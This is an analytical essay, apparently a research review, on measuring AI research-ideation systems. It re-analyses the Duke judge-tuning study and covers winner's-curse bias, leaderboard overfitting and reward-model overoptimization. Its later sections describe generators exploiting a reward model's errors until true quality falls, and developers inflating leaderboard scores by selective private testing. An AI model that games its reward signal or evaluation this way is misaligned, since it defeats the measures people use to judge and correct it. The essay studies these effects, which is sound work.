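The judge's scores matched human ratings only weakly, even after tuning. In the first version of the paper, their correlation with scientists' scores for the first-wave ideas rose from 0.193 to 0.320. Squaring these figures shows that the judge accounted for about 4 per cent of the variance in human scores before tuning and 10 per cent after. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the judge would agree with a scientist about which of two ideas is better 56 per cent of the time before tuning and 60 per cent after. The 0.320 is probably slightly too high, because most of the ideas were also used to tune the judge.

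A correlation of 0.320 isn't unusually poor for an LLM that rates research ideas. Bao and colleagues prompted three models to rate hypotheses, and no model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any dimension. *IdeaScientist* (2026) reports that its three best judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of two experts' ratings on 50 proposals. That test was easier, since averaging two experts' ratings removes some noise, and proposals from nine systems probably vary more than the six best ideas from one.

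More data can produce a closer fit. Bao and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-14B, on their survey ratings, and the biology version agreed with scientists on 62 to 69 per cent of pairs, depending on the dimension. The best general-purpose reward models stayed near chance. Bao and colleagues had 25,139 sets of ratings, whereas six AI ideas for each of 41 faculty members come to only 246.

Zhang and colleagues also report a larger improvement in prediction error on held-out ideas, from 15.35 for a judge that weighted every dimension equally to 1.86 for the recalibrated judge. The 15.35 is odd, because a prediction on a 0-to-10 scale can't miss by more than 10 points. If the figures are average errors in points, the equal-weights judge must have made predictions far outside the scale. It would do so if it added up the eight dimension scores, which total between 8 and 30.

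If they are squared errors, the typical error was √15.35, or 3.9 points. An unscaled average of the dimension scores could easily be off by that much, since it can't exceed 3.75 and the control idea's overall score was around 6. On either reading, much of the improvement may come from putting the predictions on the right scale, which doesn't change which ideas rank highest. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the rise from 0.193 to 0.320 is the better measure of what tuning achieved.

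The experiment is therefore a mild test of overfitting. Eight weights fitted to about 200 ideas can't capture many of the raters' quirks, and a judge that accounts for a tenth of the variance does not match their opinions closely. The second survey provides little evidence about a system trained hard against human ratings.

### The drift-corrected result

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how much of the 0.29-point rise came from better ideas and how much from more generous scientists. Their drift correction subtracts the change in the control idea's score from the change in the AI ideas' scores:

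corrected gain = (AI ideas in wave 2 − AI ideas in wave 1) − (control in wave 2 − control in wave 1)

With the rounded averages, this gives 0.29 − 0.44 = −0.15 (−0.156 before rounding). The AI ideas gained slightly less than an unchanged idea. Zhang and colleagues also ran the comparison without the ideas that appeared in both surveys, because those could not have become better or worse. The table compares these results with those of the first version, which left out three participants.

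| | AI ideas | Control idea | Corrected gain | 95% interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 57 people | +0.28 | +0.61 | −0.333 | −0.861 to 0.194 | 0.211 |
| Revised version, 63 people | +0.29 | +0.44 | −0.156 | −0.766 to 0.454 | 0.611 |
| Revised version, unshared ideas only | +0.57 | about +0.45 | +0.12 | about −0.5 to 0.75 | 0.703 |

The two approximate entries in the last row follow from its other figures. The raw gain for unshared ideas is twice the overall gain, and the corrected gain is slightly positive, whereas overall it is slightly negative. This row is the more direct test of tuning, since recalibration could only affect the ideas it replaced. None of the corrected gains differs significantly from zero.

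In the first version, Zhang and colleagues say that a simple subtraction for each participant confirms their mixed-effects model of individual ratings. Both analyses give −0.333, but they average the same numbers because everyone rated six AI ideas and one control idea in each wave. The matching results therefore confirm that the arithmetic is right but provide no further evidence.

### How large a gain could the study have missed?

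The interval for the main result runs from a loss of 0.766 points to a gain of 0.454. Tuning could therefore have made the selection worse, or it could have helped by more than the raw gain of 0.29.

The width of the interval also shows what the study was capable of finding. Half the width is 0.61 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.305. To have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, a study needs a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors:

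2.8 × 0.305 ≈ 0.85 points

If tuning had really improved the ideas by 0.3 points, roughly the size of the raw gain, a study this size would have detected it about one time in six.

One can also estimate how big a gain the recalibration should have produced. The best three of 50 ideas lie, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean of the judge's scores. Human ratings of those ideas should be above the average for the pool by 1.9 standard deviations times the judge's correlation with human ratings. Zhang and colleagues don't report how widely scores for AI ideas vary, but the control idea's scores had a standard deviation of about 2.46 points. Using that figure:

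- preset weights: 0.193 × 1.9 × 2.46 ≈ 0.9 points above the pool average
- fitted weights: 0.320 × 1.9 × 2.46 ≈ 1.5 points above the pool average

The gain expected from the study's own judge is the difference, 0.6 points. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the correlations hold for the whole pool of 100 ideas, and the true figure is probably lower because the 0.320 is generous. If the gain were 0.6 points, a study of this size would still have had only about a 50% chance of finding it statistically significant.

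Much of the imprecision comes from using a single control idea. Averaging scores across six AI ideas reduces noise, but subtracting the score of one control idea adds more. Each person's change on the control idea had a standard deviation of about 2.24 points, compared with 2.42 (0.305 × √63) for the corrected gain. If the changes in a person's control and AI scores were unrelated, the control idea would account for 2.24² / 2.42², or about 86 per cent, of the variance in the corrected gain. By the same reasoning, six control ideas per person would have reduced the detectable gain to a little under half a point.

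The interval may also be too narrow, because the 63 participants came from only 21 labs and everyone in a lab rated the same AI ideas, as with the control idea.

### Would the AI ideas have shifted as much as the control?

The drift correction is a form of difference-in-differences, a method economists use to estimate what a policy did when other things were changing too. It compares the change in a group that received a treatment with the change in a group that didn't. *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) explains the assumption behind it, called parallel trends: the change in the untreated group captures everything that would have moved the outcome over time, apart from the treatment. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) writes it as:

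E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰ | A) = E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰)

Here Y₀⁰ and Y₁⁰ are the outcomes before and after if nobody had received the treatment, E is the average, and A indicates who received the treatment. The equation means that, without the treatment, the treated and untreated groups would have changed by the same amount on average.

At Duke, the groups are the AI ideas and the human-written control, and the treatment is the recalibration. Without the recalibration, the judge would presumably have picked the same six ideas from the same pool again. So the assumption is that scientists who saw those six AI ideas a second time would have raised their scores by 0.44 points, as they did for the human-written control.

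One reason to doubt this is that familiarity may have raised the control idea's score. About half of the AI ideas in the second survey were new and couldn't have benefited from familiarity, so subtracting the control's rise would lower their scores too much. The correction could also be too small. If better AI ideas made the control look weaker by comparison, its score would have risen by less than the true shift in standards, and subtracting that rise would leave the tuned system's scores too high.

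The ideas that appeared in both surveys offer a check on the assumption, because they are in effect extra control ideas. Zhang and colleagues don't report how their scores changed, but one can estimate it. On average 2.78 ideas were repeated and 3.22 were not. Suppose that the amount of overlap a person had is unrelated to how their scores changed. Then the overall change is a weighted average of the changes in the two groups:

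0.29 = (2.78 × change in repeated ideas + 3.22 × 0.57) / 6

Solving this gives a change of about −0.03 for the repeated AI ideas. The same people who rated the control idea 0.44 points higher seem to have rated these ideas about the same as before. If the repeated ideas are the right measure of how standards shifted, nothing should be subtracted from the new ideas' gain, and tuning produced ideas about 0.6 points better than the ones they replaced. If the control idea is the right measure, the improvement is 0.12 points.

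This estimate is approximate and noisy. It rests on about 175 repeated ratings, and if each was as variable as the control idea's, a gap this large between the control and the repeated ideas would arise by chance about one time in six or seven. The estimate could also be biased. An idea that scored high by luck in the first survey shifted the fitted weights slightly in its own favour, so it was slightly more likely to be picked again and then to score lower. This effect should be small because the weights were fitted to about 200 ideas.

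Still, the estimate fits the other evidence. When each unchanged idea counts equally, human and AI ideas together rose by an average of roughly 0.09 points, close to the 0.13 in the side study where 24 people rated every idea twice. Subtracting 0.13 instead of 0.44 from the AI ideas' overall rise would change the corrected gain from −0.16 to +0.16. Zhang and colleagues have released the survey responses, which should allow a direct comparison of each repeated idea's two scores in place of these approximations.

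The assumption can fail badly for an individual participant. When Zhang and colleagues drop the most extreme rater, the control idea's average rise falls from 0.44 to 0.31. Multiplying each average by the number of people gives total rises of about 28 and 19 points, so this person must have raised the control idea's score by about nine points on a 0-to-10 scale. Yet the average change for the AI ideas is +0.29 with or without this rater, so this person's AI scores changed by less than a point. The participant-level correction still subtracts nine points from all of this person's second-wave AI ratings, turning a 7 into a −2. Leaving this person out moves the corrected gain from −0.16 to about −0.02.

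### Was the gain transient?

Zhang and colleagues measured the tuned system's ideas only once, so they could not have observed a gain that appeared and then faded. That would have required at least two measurements, one soon after tuning and one later. If the drift correction is right, tuning produced no gain, and scientists were only scoring everything more generously. There may have been a real gain if the correction is wrong, but nobody knows how long it lasted.

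A transient gain is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other main claim, that scientists became more lenient while the weights they gave to each criterion stayed stable. The recalibrated judge only ranks ideas, and a general rise in leniency doesn't change a ranking. If originality and effectiveness counted for as much in the second survey as in the first, then weights fitted to the first survey were still right for the second, and the improvement in selection should have lasted. Past ratings go out of date in the way Zhang and colleagues warn about only if the weights change, or if scientists change their minds about particular kinds of idea.

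In the first version, Zhang and colleagues also report that the recalibrated judge's correlation with human scores was significantly weaker in the second wave, which they attribute to drifting standards. But selection would weaken the correlation even if nobody's standards had changed. The second-wave ideas were the judge's own top 6 per cent, so its scores for them were close together, and a narrow range of scores lowers the correlation. If a judge's scores correlate at 0.32 with human scores across a whole pool and both follow bell curves, the correlation among the judge's top 6 per cent is about 0.13. The first-wave ideas were selected using the preset weights instead, so the recalibrated judge's scores for them would have been more spread out.

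The raters had also changed. The judge was tuned on ratings from 41 faculty members, but only 21 of them were in the final sample. The other 42 participants, two thirds of the sample, were postdocs, students and research staff whose ratings had played no part in the tuning. This may not have mattered much. *TIGER* (2026), which trains a separate reward model on each researcher's ratings, also tested each model on the other researchers' choices. For one of its two human researchers, the model trained on that person's own ratings predicted 80 per cent of choices correctly, and the model trained on the other's predicted 75 per cent. For the other researcher, the figures were 77 and 75 per cent. Two people are too few to show how much tastes differ between professors and students.

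Zhang and colleagues answer some of these doubts by pointing out that the result holds however they treat outliers. The P value for the corrected gain is at least 0.6 under all eight of their treatments. But two of the treatments remove nobody and four remove the same person, so the eight produce only four different samples. And a study with too few people to detect a modest gain will usually produce no significant result, whichever outliers the researchers remove.

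The experiment lacked a group that received the untuned judge's ideas in the second survey. If half the participants had received them, both groups would have been rating at the same time, and any general change in leniency would have affected both equally. The difference between their scores would have measured the effect of tuning without a control idea or an assumption about how its score moves. In the revised version, Zhang and colleagues propose a replication with several groups that receive different treatments at the same time.

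*TIGER* compares its system's ideas with ideas from GPT-4.1. That comparison alone wouldn't isolate the effect of tuning, since two generators can differ in many ways. But *TIGER* also tests the system with parts of the method removed, including the reward for matching a researcher's taste. This test is much closer to the comparison missing at Duke.

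## How does reusing one set of ratings overstate progress?

Scores can rise without any real improvement when scientists use the same ratings both to pick the best system and to show that it deserved to be picked, even if their standards never change. A high rating is partly luck, so picking by ratings favours systems that got lucky, and that luck doesn't carry over when someone rates the winner again.

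### Why the best-rated ideas fall on a second rating

Suppose a scientist's ratings for a pool of ideas average 6 out of 10, a figure assumed for illustration, and have a reliability of 0.586, the value from Duke. She gives one idea a 9. To predict what she will give it next month, write each rating as a settled opinion plus noise:

first rating = opinion + noise₁

second rating = opinion + noise₂

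The best straight-line prediction of the second rating from the first has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the first. If the two noise terms are unrelated to each other and to her opinion, the two ratings have only the opinion in common, so their covariance is the variance of the opinion. The slope is then the reliability:

slope = opinion variance / (opinion variance + noise variance) = 0.586

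expected second rating = 6 + 0.586 × (9 − 6) ≈ 7.8

The idea loses 1.2 points although neither it nor the scientist has changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Low scores tend to rise for the same reason, so an idea that got a 3 should get about 4.2 next time.

The calculation assumes that her standards stay the same, that she doesn't just repeat her first score from memory, and that her expected second rating rises in a straight line with her first, as it would if the ratings followed bell curves. The scale stops at 10, which bends the line near the top. A reliability of 0.586 is also probably too high for one person's ratings of different ideas, because it includes differences in leniency between raters. With a reliability of 0.4, the expected second rating would be 7.2.

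Averaging several ratings reduces the expected drop. Three ratings with independent errors have a combined reliability of 3 × 0.586 / (1 + 2 × 0.586), or 0.81, and an idea that averages 9 across them should average about 8.4 when rated again.

Regression to the mean can also hide a change in standards. Say a developer keeps the ideas that scientists rated 7 and asks the same scientists to rate them again. If their standards haven't changed, the average should drop to 6.6. But if they have become 0.4 points more generous, it will be 7.0 again. The developer would wrongly conclude that the ideas had held up and the raters had been steady, when both averages were 0.4 points too high, the first because of selection and the second because of leniency.

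The Duke comparison largely avoids this problem. An automated judge picked the AI ideas for the first survey before any scientist had rated them, and Zhang and colleagues chose the control papers partly by their citations, so neither group started with unusually lucky ratings. If they had used the best-rated idea from the first survey as the control, its score would probably have dropped, and they might have mistaken the drop for a sign of stricter standards.

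### Picking the luckiest of many variants

The same thing happens to systems. Imagine a fixed set of 200 ideas, each with one expert rating, and 20 versions of a filter that each pick ten ideas from the set. The versions are equally good, in that each one's picks would average 6 if the ratings contained no noise. The noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 1.585 points, the standard error of measurement at Duke, so the noise in an average of ten ratings has a standard deviation of 1.585 / √10, or about 0.5 points.

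If no two versions pick the same idea, their scores are 20 independent draws, and the highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning version should therefore score about 6.9, and the developer reports an improvement of 0.9 points over a typical version. New ratings of the same ten ideas would bring their average back to 6.

Versions that pick many of the same ideas share the same lucky ratings, so luck separates their scores less. If their scores correlate at ρ, the excess that luck adds to the best score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

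| Versions tried | Winner's excess, no shared noise | Winner's excess, scores correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| 20 | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 1.3 points | 0.9 points |

This is the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize's value the most. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated its size on 14 AI benchmarks. They drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on that sample, and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all the tasks. They repeated this thousands of times and scaled down the average gap, because the samples are smaller and therefore noisier than the full benchmark.

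The top scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. The two largest corrections, 3.07 and 3.86 points, were on the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the correction was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the correction.

As a check, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark at random, chose the leader on one half and scored it on the other. Leaders scored 2.38 points higher on the half used to choose them, and the correction reduced this gap to 0.73 points. None of the 14 benchmarks ranks systems by human votes, but the same arithmetic applies to any noisy score.

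### When each choice builds on the last

Developers usually improve a system through successive changes rather than by choosing among 20 finished versions. They reword a prompt, keep the new wording if the score rises, then adjust the filter and check against the same ratings again. Each change they keep because the score rose fits the system slightly to the noise in the ratings, and this effect accumulates.

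An extreme example shows how quickly reusing one set of ratings can overstate progress. An expert has picked the better idea in each of 200 pairs, and a developer scores many automated judges, all guessing at random, against those picks. She reverses the answers of any judge that scored below 50 per cent, which raises its score above 50 per cent, and then has all the judges vote. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack of this kind on competition leaderboards.

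| Random judges | Score of the best single judge | Score of the majority vote | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57% | 60% | 50% |
| 100 | 59% | 71% | 50% |
| 500 | 61% | 90% | 50% |

Picking the best judge uses the verdicts only once, at the end, whereas the vote uses a little information from every score. After 500 scores, the developer has more or less reconstructed the verdicts without learning anything about ideas. No honest developer would do this deliberately, but keeping whichever changes raise the score is a milder version of it.

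Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis because each choice of what to test depends on earlier results. If a developer fixes *k* systems in advance and scores them on *n* examples, the largest error in the scores grows slowly with *k*, roughly as √(log *k* / *n*). If the choices are adaptive, it can grow as √(*k* / *n*). A test set large enough for thousands of systems chosen in advance may therefore be too small for a few hundred adaptive steps.

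*The reusable holdout* (Dwork and colleagues, 2015) proposes a defence that borrows from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without revealing any individual's record. The developer can look freely at a training set but can query the test set only through a program. For each question, the program compares the answers from the two sets. If they are close, it returns the training answer, which gives the developer no new information about the test set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, the developer has overfitted the training set, and the program returns the test answer with noise added.

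Each disagreement uses up part of a budget. Until the budget runs out, every answer is, with high probability, close to the value for the whole population the examples came from. The analyst can ask an enormous number of questions, and the budget can grow roughly with the square of the number of test examples. Dwork and colleagues tried the method on artificial data with random labels, where no classifier can do better than 50 per cent. Reusing an ordinary test set to choose variables gave a measured accuracy of over 60 per cent, while reusing the protected one gave about 50.

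Blum and Hardt's Ladder does less but is simpler. The leaderboard stores the best score so far. When a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it shows the old score again. The random judges above would get almost no hints from it, because small differences never appear. The Ladder guarantees that the best published score stays close to the true performance of the best submission so far, whatever strategy the competitors use. This guarantee doesn't cover the scores of other submissions.

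These guarantees would be weak for somebody reusing a few hundred idea ratings. The Ladder's worst-case error is proportional to the cube root of log(*kn*) / *n*. For *k* = 100 submissions, and ignoring a constant factor, that is 0.07 with *n* = 50,000 test examples and 0.37 with *n* = 200, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. Both methods also assume that the test set is a fair sample of what one wants to know. They limit overfitting to the particular ideas and the noise in their ratings, but not overfitting to a bias that the whole panel shares.

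### What happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet

The theory describes the worst case, and the best-known benchmark in computer vision did much better. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and researchers spent years comparing models on the same 50,000 validation images. Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected photographs from Flickr and had crowd workers confirm what each one showed.

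Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, but the models kept almost the same order. A model that was one point better on the old images was about 1.1 points better on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark that Recht and colleagues also rebuilt, the figure was 1.7 points. If the newer models had led because of years of tuning on the old test set, their lead should have shrunk on new images. The lead grew instead, which is strong evidence against severe overfitting from reuse.

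Much of the fall in accuracy seems to have been regression to the mean. Recht and colleagues matched new images to old ones by the share of crowd workers who agreed that a photograph showed its category. Each share was a noisy estimate because it came from a small number of workers. Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, pointed out that the new photographs came from a pool with lower agreement on average, so a new photograph that matched an old one had often done so by chance and was really harder to recognise. After they corrected for this, only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point fall remained unexplained.

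Competitions on the website Kaggle provide similar evidence. Entrants see their scores on a public test set throughout a contest, but a hidden set decides the final result. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared results on the two sets in over a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Beyer and colleagues (2020) reached a less reassuring result in *Are we done with ImageNet?* by keeping the images and replacing the labels. Each image originally had only one label, even if it showed a desk, a lamp and a keyboard. They had several models suggest labels for each image. For about half of the images, the models didn't all agree with the original label, so human raters decided which suggestions were correct.

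Recent progress looked smaller on these new labels. Among earlier models, a one-point gain on the old labels came with a gain of roughly 0.9 points on the new ones, but among more recent models the figure was only about 0.5. The best models even matched the new labels more often than the old labels did. Some slowdown would be natural as models approach the limits of any set of labels, but the smaller gains also suggest that newer models had partly learned patterns specific to the original labels, such as which of three objects was usually labelled.

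The two studies are compatible because they changed different things. Recht and colleagues used new photographs but imitated the original labelling procedure, so a model that had learned the quirks of that procedure kept its advantage. Beyer and colleagues changed the procedure and showed that part of the advantage came from those quirks. Similarly, an ideation system tuned to one panel's ratings could do well on new ideas rated by that panel but lose much of its lead when a different panel rates them.

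### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Leaderboards based on human preferences resemble idea ratings more than ImageNet does, because in both cases nobody can look up the right answer. The most prominent is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Like Ideation Arena, it turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model.

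Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies tested many unreleased models at once and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

To test how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model on LMArena's leaderboard. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is statistically correct, but a company can still use this noise to raise its published score by entering many copies and publishing only the highest result.

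The main dispute is over the size of the effect. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found a large gain from private testing, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replied that the figure depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary, and estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

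A rough calculation narrows the gap between the two sides. For evenly matched models, the standard error of a score is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 50 identical models would then score about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure. But the intervals around the scores of Cohere's two copies imply a standard error of about 11 points, which would put the best of 27 identical models about 22 points too high. The bias is therefore modest with many votes and substantial with few, but well short of 100 points in both cases.

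The operators make a stronger point in *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation. A company's variants usually differ, and a leaderboard that helps it find the better one is working as intended. Only the part of the winner's lead that comes from luck is bias. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Some of that 38-point gap may well reflect a real difference between the versions, but one score for each isn't enough to tell how much.

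Chatbot Arena also keeps collecting votes, which can dilute a lucky early score, whereas a lucky score on a fixed set of ratings stays as it is. Under LMArena's September 2025 policy, a privately tested model's score is preliminary until enough visitors have voted on the model after its release. If a model was lucky in its first 1,000 votes and then gets 2,000 ordinary ones, pooling them cuts the excess in its score to a third.

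New votes don't reveal how many variants a company tried and dropped. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about software, criticised the operators' first reply for not addressing this, since the public could also learn from the withheld scores how well each company is doing. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) ask how many hidden variants a company could have tried before its published lead no longer held. The answer depends on how similar the variants are. In their examples, 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

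Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models automatically. The top model led by 2.61 standard errors, which would be clearly significant if its developer had entered only that model. At two illustrative levels of similarity, the lead would remain significant with 13 to 17 hidden variants, but not with 27. Of 394 gaps between neighbouring models from different developers, 391 were too small to be significant even without hidden variants. Yang and Chen exclude the adaptive case, in which a developer builds new variants in response to earlier scores.

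Singh and colleagues looked for that kind of adaptation too. They trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with none, 30 per cent or 70 per cent of it from Chatbot Arena. As that share increased, the copies' win rate against a Llama model on 500 difficult questions from the site rose from 23.5 to 42.7 to 49.9 per cent. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not improve (66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent). They take this difference as a sign of overfitting to the leaderboard.

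LMArena objects that the 500 questions are a static set scored by an LLM, with no human votes. A model could also become better at answering open questions without knowing more facts, and MMLU would not measure that improvement. The experiment shows that the gains were specialised, but not that they were spurious. Specialising helps partly because questions recur. Of the questions that Singh and colleagues saw in December 2024, 7.3 per cent came up again word for word in January.

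### Are idea ratings more exposed?

Sets of idea ratings are probably easier to overfit than ImageNet was, because they are smaller and noisier. This is an inference, since none of the studies above retested a benchmark of research ideas.

How much reuse overstates progress depends mostly on the size of the test set. On 50,000 images, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 85 per cent of the time has a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, so the highest-scoring of 100 equally good models would appear only 0.4 points more accurate than it is. On 200 pairs of ideas, the highest-scoring of 100 random judges looked nine points more accurate than it was. Zhang and colleagues tuned their judge to a similarly small set of 246 ratings of AI ideas, and Wang and colleagues checked theirs against experts on 100 pairs.

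Idea ratings are also noisier than image labels, and the improvements developers look for are small relative to that noise. The raw gain at Duke was 0.29 points, while a single rating has an error of about 1.6. A system can also learn a small panel's tastes, as the newer vision models seem to have learned the quirks of ImageNet's labelling.

Even in Ideation Arena, the largest of these sets, chance could account for a narrow lead. Each system has about 430 comparisons, so the same rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 17 points per system and 24 for the difference between two. GPT-5.1 leads AI-Researcher by 17 points, so either could be the better system. If they are equally good, whichever came out ahead would on average score nine or ten points above its true strength. Luck would explain little of the 177 points that AI-Researcher's workflow adds to DeepSeek V3.2, because the best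 of five equally good workflows would gain only about 20 points that way.

The risk of overfitting also depends on how often people reuse a set of ratings. Idea ratings have been safer in this respect because a set has often served a single project, as at Duke, whereas thousands of teams tested models on ImageNet. The risk grows if a set becomes a public benchmark on which many teams try to raise their scores, or if a developer runs an automated search that checks thousands of small changes against the same few hundred ratings.

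## What happens when a system is trained against a model of past ratings?

The system usually gets better for a while and then worse, even though its score from the model keeps rising. The model makes the same mistakes every time, so the system can learn to exploit them. Chance errors in human ratings can also inflate a system's score, but they don't repeat in the same way.

### How ratings become a target

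A generator in training produces thousands of ideas that nobody has rated, so developers fit a reward model to the ratings they have and use it to score the rest. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to train chatbots. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit the reward model to the raters' choices with the same Bradley–Terry formula as in Ideation Arena, except that here it scores single answers instead of whole systems.

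Developers then use the scores in one of two ways. In best-of-n selection, the generator writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the generator so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Either way, most developers collect preferences once and fit the reward model to that fixed set, according to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025).

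A judge can do well on a test and still be a bad training target. Suppose one idea in 1,000 has a flaw that causes the judge to wrongly give it the highest score of all. A test on 200 random ideas has only an 18 per cent chance of including such an idea, so the judge would probably pass. If a developer then uses the judge to pick the best of ten ideas, a flawed one wins about 1 per cent of the time, rising to 63 per cent when there are 1,000 ideas to pick from. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because it rewards the generator for the flawed idea and the generator then produces more ideas like it.

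This is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### The gold score rises, then falls

Asking people to rate answers at every stage of training would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human raters in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. This "gold" model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a generator against a smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

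The small model's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first, peaked and then fell, which is over-optimisation. Two formulas describe the gold score *R*:

best-of-n selection: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here *d* measures the distance between the tuned generator and the original as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is the average, over the tuned generator's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its original probability. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. The original generator has a gold score of 0, and all logarithms are natural.

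For best-of-n selection, the divergence follows directly from the number of candidates:

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

The table works through one curve with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence | Distance (d) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
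| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = α / 2β, which is 2 here, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Just 16 candidates give 90 per cent of the best possible gain. With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Distances under the two methods aren't comparable, though, because reinforcement learning moves the generator much further for the same gain.

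Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Neither noisy ratings nor changing standards can explain the fall. The gold model stayed the same throughout and always preferred the answer it scored higher, so its labels contained no random errors. Gao and colleagues also show that ordinary noise would not produce such a curve. If a judge's score is quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, answers with higher scores are still better on average, but less good than their scores suggest, by the same ratio as in regression to the mean.

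Answer quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the answers become more unusual. Suppose longer answers are better throughout the training data. The reward model may then give higher scores to longer answers at any length, and the generator will keep making answers longer after the extra length has stopped helping.

One riddle in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado. The small model scored that sentence at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but the gold model scored it at −0.34. From 30,000, the small model picked a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Scores on a single question are erratic, but the pothole's score shows that the gold model is also only a stand-in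 for the truth. The experiment measures how far a reward model departs from its gold standard, not how far either departs from the truth.

Larger reward models and more data both improved gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. That threshold doesn't apply directly to the work at Duke, where Zhang and colleagues fitted only a handful of weights to an existing judge's scores.

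In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how much more data helps. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that best-of-n selection could reach grew roughly with √(log M). If the gain were exactly proportional to that, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40 per cent. For the smallest reward model, a curve in log M fits almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

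Their theory also gives a rule for when to stop, which is that the KL divergence should grow with log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. Choosing among *n* candidates gives a divergence close to log *n* − 1 for large *n*, so a developer with twice as many comparisons can safely choose among roughly twice as many candidates. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested any of this with human raters.

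Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the generator directly on the preference data, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula above fits these methods too. In its experiments, correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

### Does relabelling during training help?

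A reward model is trained on answers from an early generator and then used to score answers from a later one. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this mismatch can keep training from reaching the best generator, even with unlimited data, if the reward model can't reproduce human preferences perfectly. In that case, training produces the reward model that best fits the early answers, which generally isn't the one that best fits the later ones.

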